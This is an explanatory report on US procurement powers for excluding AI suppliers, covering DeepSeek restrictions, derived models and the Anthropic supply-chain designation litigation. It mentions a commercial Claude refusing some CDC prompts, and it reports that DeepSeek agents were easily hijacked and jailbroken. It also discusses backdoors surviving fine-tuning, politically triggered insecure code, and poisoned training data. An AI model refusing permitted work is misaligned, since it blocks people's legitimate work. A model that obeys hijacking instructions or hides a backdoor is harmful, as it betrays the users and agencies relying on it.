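| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
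|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | Head of any executive agency |
| Whose tampering counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems and technology bought for them | Information technology more broadly, including cloud services |
| Advice required | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | Joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
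| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Much the same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone if the need is urgent |
| Court review | Ordinary federal courts, but no bid protest if officials withhold their reasons | D.C. Circuit only |

FASCSA also allows broader orders. The Federal Acquisition Security Council can recommend that Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the Director of National Intelligence exclude a product or company across the agencies each one covers. A 2023 FAR clause requires contractors to check for such orders at least every three months and report any barred product they find in their federal work.

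The products a contractor must remove depend on which power officials use. Section 3252 does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, so a defense firm could keep using a barred company's model to run its own payroll. FASCSA can cover technology embedded in other products, as AI models often are.

Both powers can apply to AI, because both definitions cover tampering with a product's design, and a supplier that trains a model controls its design. It is less clear what evidence of risk officials need when nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

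### Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025 as an app, a hosted service and a set of downloadable weights. Within weeks the Navy and NASA had told staff not to use it, and Commerce Department bureaus had banned it from government devices by March. The agencies needed neither exclusion power because these were internal rules about what staff may use.

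Congress went further for the military in section 1532 of the defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer off its systems, and bars contractors from using it to perform defense contracts unless they get a waiver. It also covers some other developers with ties to China or other adversary countries.

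Two bills from 2025 would have covered the rest of the government. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act targeted DeepSeek's app and any successor. The No Adversarial AI Act would have had the Council keep a list of AI from adversary countries and let agencies use listed AI only under an exception. Neither bill had passed by the end of 2025, so civilian agencies had to rely on their own policies.

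The main technical evidence came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration had asked to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the models and not to the company's Chinese service.

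Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

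These differences are large, and an agency would have good reason not to build an agent on R1-0528. But they are weak evidence for a rule based on nationality. CAISI tested one Chinese company against two leading American ones, so its results don't show whether the differences come from national origin or from how much work each developer put into safety training. CAISI found these weaknesses with ordinary tests, so a rule requiring every model to pass such tests could also have excluded R1-0528, along with any American model that did as badly.

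The case against DeepSeek's own app is stronger, because the company stores users' data in China, where the government can compel firms to help its intelligence services. An agency can avoid that problem by running the model on its own systems, but the model will still have whatever behaviour the developer trained into it.

### When an American company renames a barred model

Because DeepSeek's weights are free to download, an American company can fine-tune them, rename the result and sell access to it from servers in Virginia. Within about a month of R1's release, Perplexity, an American search company, published R1 1776, a version retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The name hints that the model is based on R1, but another company might choose a name that doesn't.

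The rules cover some versions of this better than others:

| What the agency gets | Section 1532 (defense only) | FASCSA exclusion aimed at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or hosted service | Covered | Covered |
| Unchanged DeepSeek weights on an American company's servers | Covered, since DeepSeek developed the model | Covered if the exclusion names the model as well as the company |
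| DeepSeek weights that an American company fine-tuned and renamed | Unclear | Clearly covered only if officials include derived models |
| American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

A fine-tuned DeepSeek model is a hard case because section 1532 depends on who developed the AI. The contractor that fine-tuned it could argue that it developed the new version, and the department could reply that DeepSeek did nearly all of the training. The department would have the better argument on security grounds, since fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, but contractors shouldn't have to guess whether section 1532 applies.

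Section 3252 is poorly suited to barring developers who release their model weights for free. It lets the Secretary tell a contractor not to consider a particular source for a subcontract, but a company that downloads free weights has no subcontract with their developer. The Secretary could instead set a qualification standard that rules out certain base models, then exclude any American vendor that fails it. That would work only if the vendor disclosed its base model or the department could identify it. Tests of whether one model was derived from another miss many cases, so the department would mostly depend on disclosure.

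Officials could deal with much of this by defining "derived model" in the exclusion, for example as any model whose training started from the barred weights. They would also have to decide whether hosting by an American company changes the risk. Such hosting stops the original developer from seeing the agency's data or replacing the model, but it does not remove a backdoor already in the weights.

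### The designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department (the Department of War in the court papers) had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a supplier in good standing. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, high-level FedRAMP authorisation, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

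In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

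On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported banning all business with the company. In early March the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both section 3252 and FASCSA, and its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

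The department's reasons came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He cited the company's insistence on its terms, its statements to the press, and an executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation. The department also feared that Anthropic might deliver a subverted update.

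Anthropic answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and outside cloud providers test it first. Anthropic also told the department that it did not object to the operation in question and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Judge Rita Lin set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She held that the statute is about covert sabotage by an adversary, and that an open dispute over contract terms does not show such sabotage. By then, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps, including a reasoned look at less intrusive measures, and had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She noted that, the day after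 the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, ruling for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to use old versions forever.

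The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later received the department's evidence and had a chance to respond. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion or deception. Under a broader reading, she warned, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

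The two courts differed more over the wording of the statutes than over the technology. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Both rulings leave the department free to choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

The majority's point about updates was reasonable, because a customer that needs new versions depends on the developer's choices, and testing may not reveal every change. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows that a supplier's safeguards can interfere with an agency's work without any malice. But every developer of a closed model shapes its behaviour through training, so the majority's reading could cover all of them. Anthropic differed from the others because it refused the terms and a dispute followed.

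On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

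Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. That would go further than the designation requires, but some firms may find it easier than separating their defense work from their other work.

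### Origin as a proxy for hidden flaws

The argument for judging suppliers by origin is that no scanner can reliably find a backdoor in a model, so a buyer has to consider who had the opportunity and a motive to plant one. A government that can give secret orders to a developer has both. Excluding that developer also costs less and takes less time than auditing a training run.

Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* makes a similar case for ordinary software. It cites easyjson, a widely used code library hosted under an account owned by the Russian company VK, whose chief executive is under US sanctions. Nobody found malicious code in it, but the article treats such an origin as a reason to look more closely. It proposes that defense officials look into who controls the software behind their most critical systems, without discouraging the use of open-source code.

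Some evidence suggests that a model's origin can affect its behavior in hidden ways. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary conditions. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. An agency would still want to avoid the insecure code, and a standard test without the political wording would not have revealed the increase.

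However, a supplier's country of origin would not have predicted many past attacks. SolarWinds was a Texas company, and the compromised agent-framework package was Microsoft's. An outsider can also poison web pages that American developers train on. A ban on Chinese models would not stop any of these attacks, and it could do harm if officials then checked domestic models less carefully.

The Anthropic dispute also supports the objection that officials can use a security label to win an argument about something else. The courts disagree about whether that happened. Lin found that the department was punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that it was protecting its ability to use a tool it had paid for. But under the majority's reading, an agency doesn't have to show that a supplier would do anything underhand. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of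 Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticises the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

A supplier's origin is most useful when officials can explain how the supplier's position would lead to harm. For DeepSeek's hosted service, they can point to data stored in China. For its downloaded weights, they can point to possible hidden behaviour, a risk that also exists for American models, although different people could exploit it. If officials had to explain in their written finding how the harm would occur, and why testing or using an unchanging copy of the model would not be enough, a court could more easily tell a security judgement from a dispute over terms.
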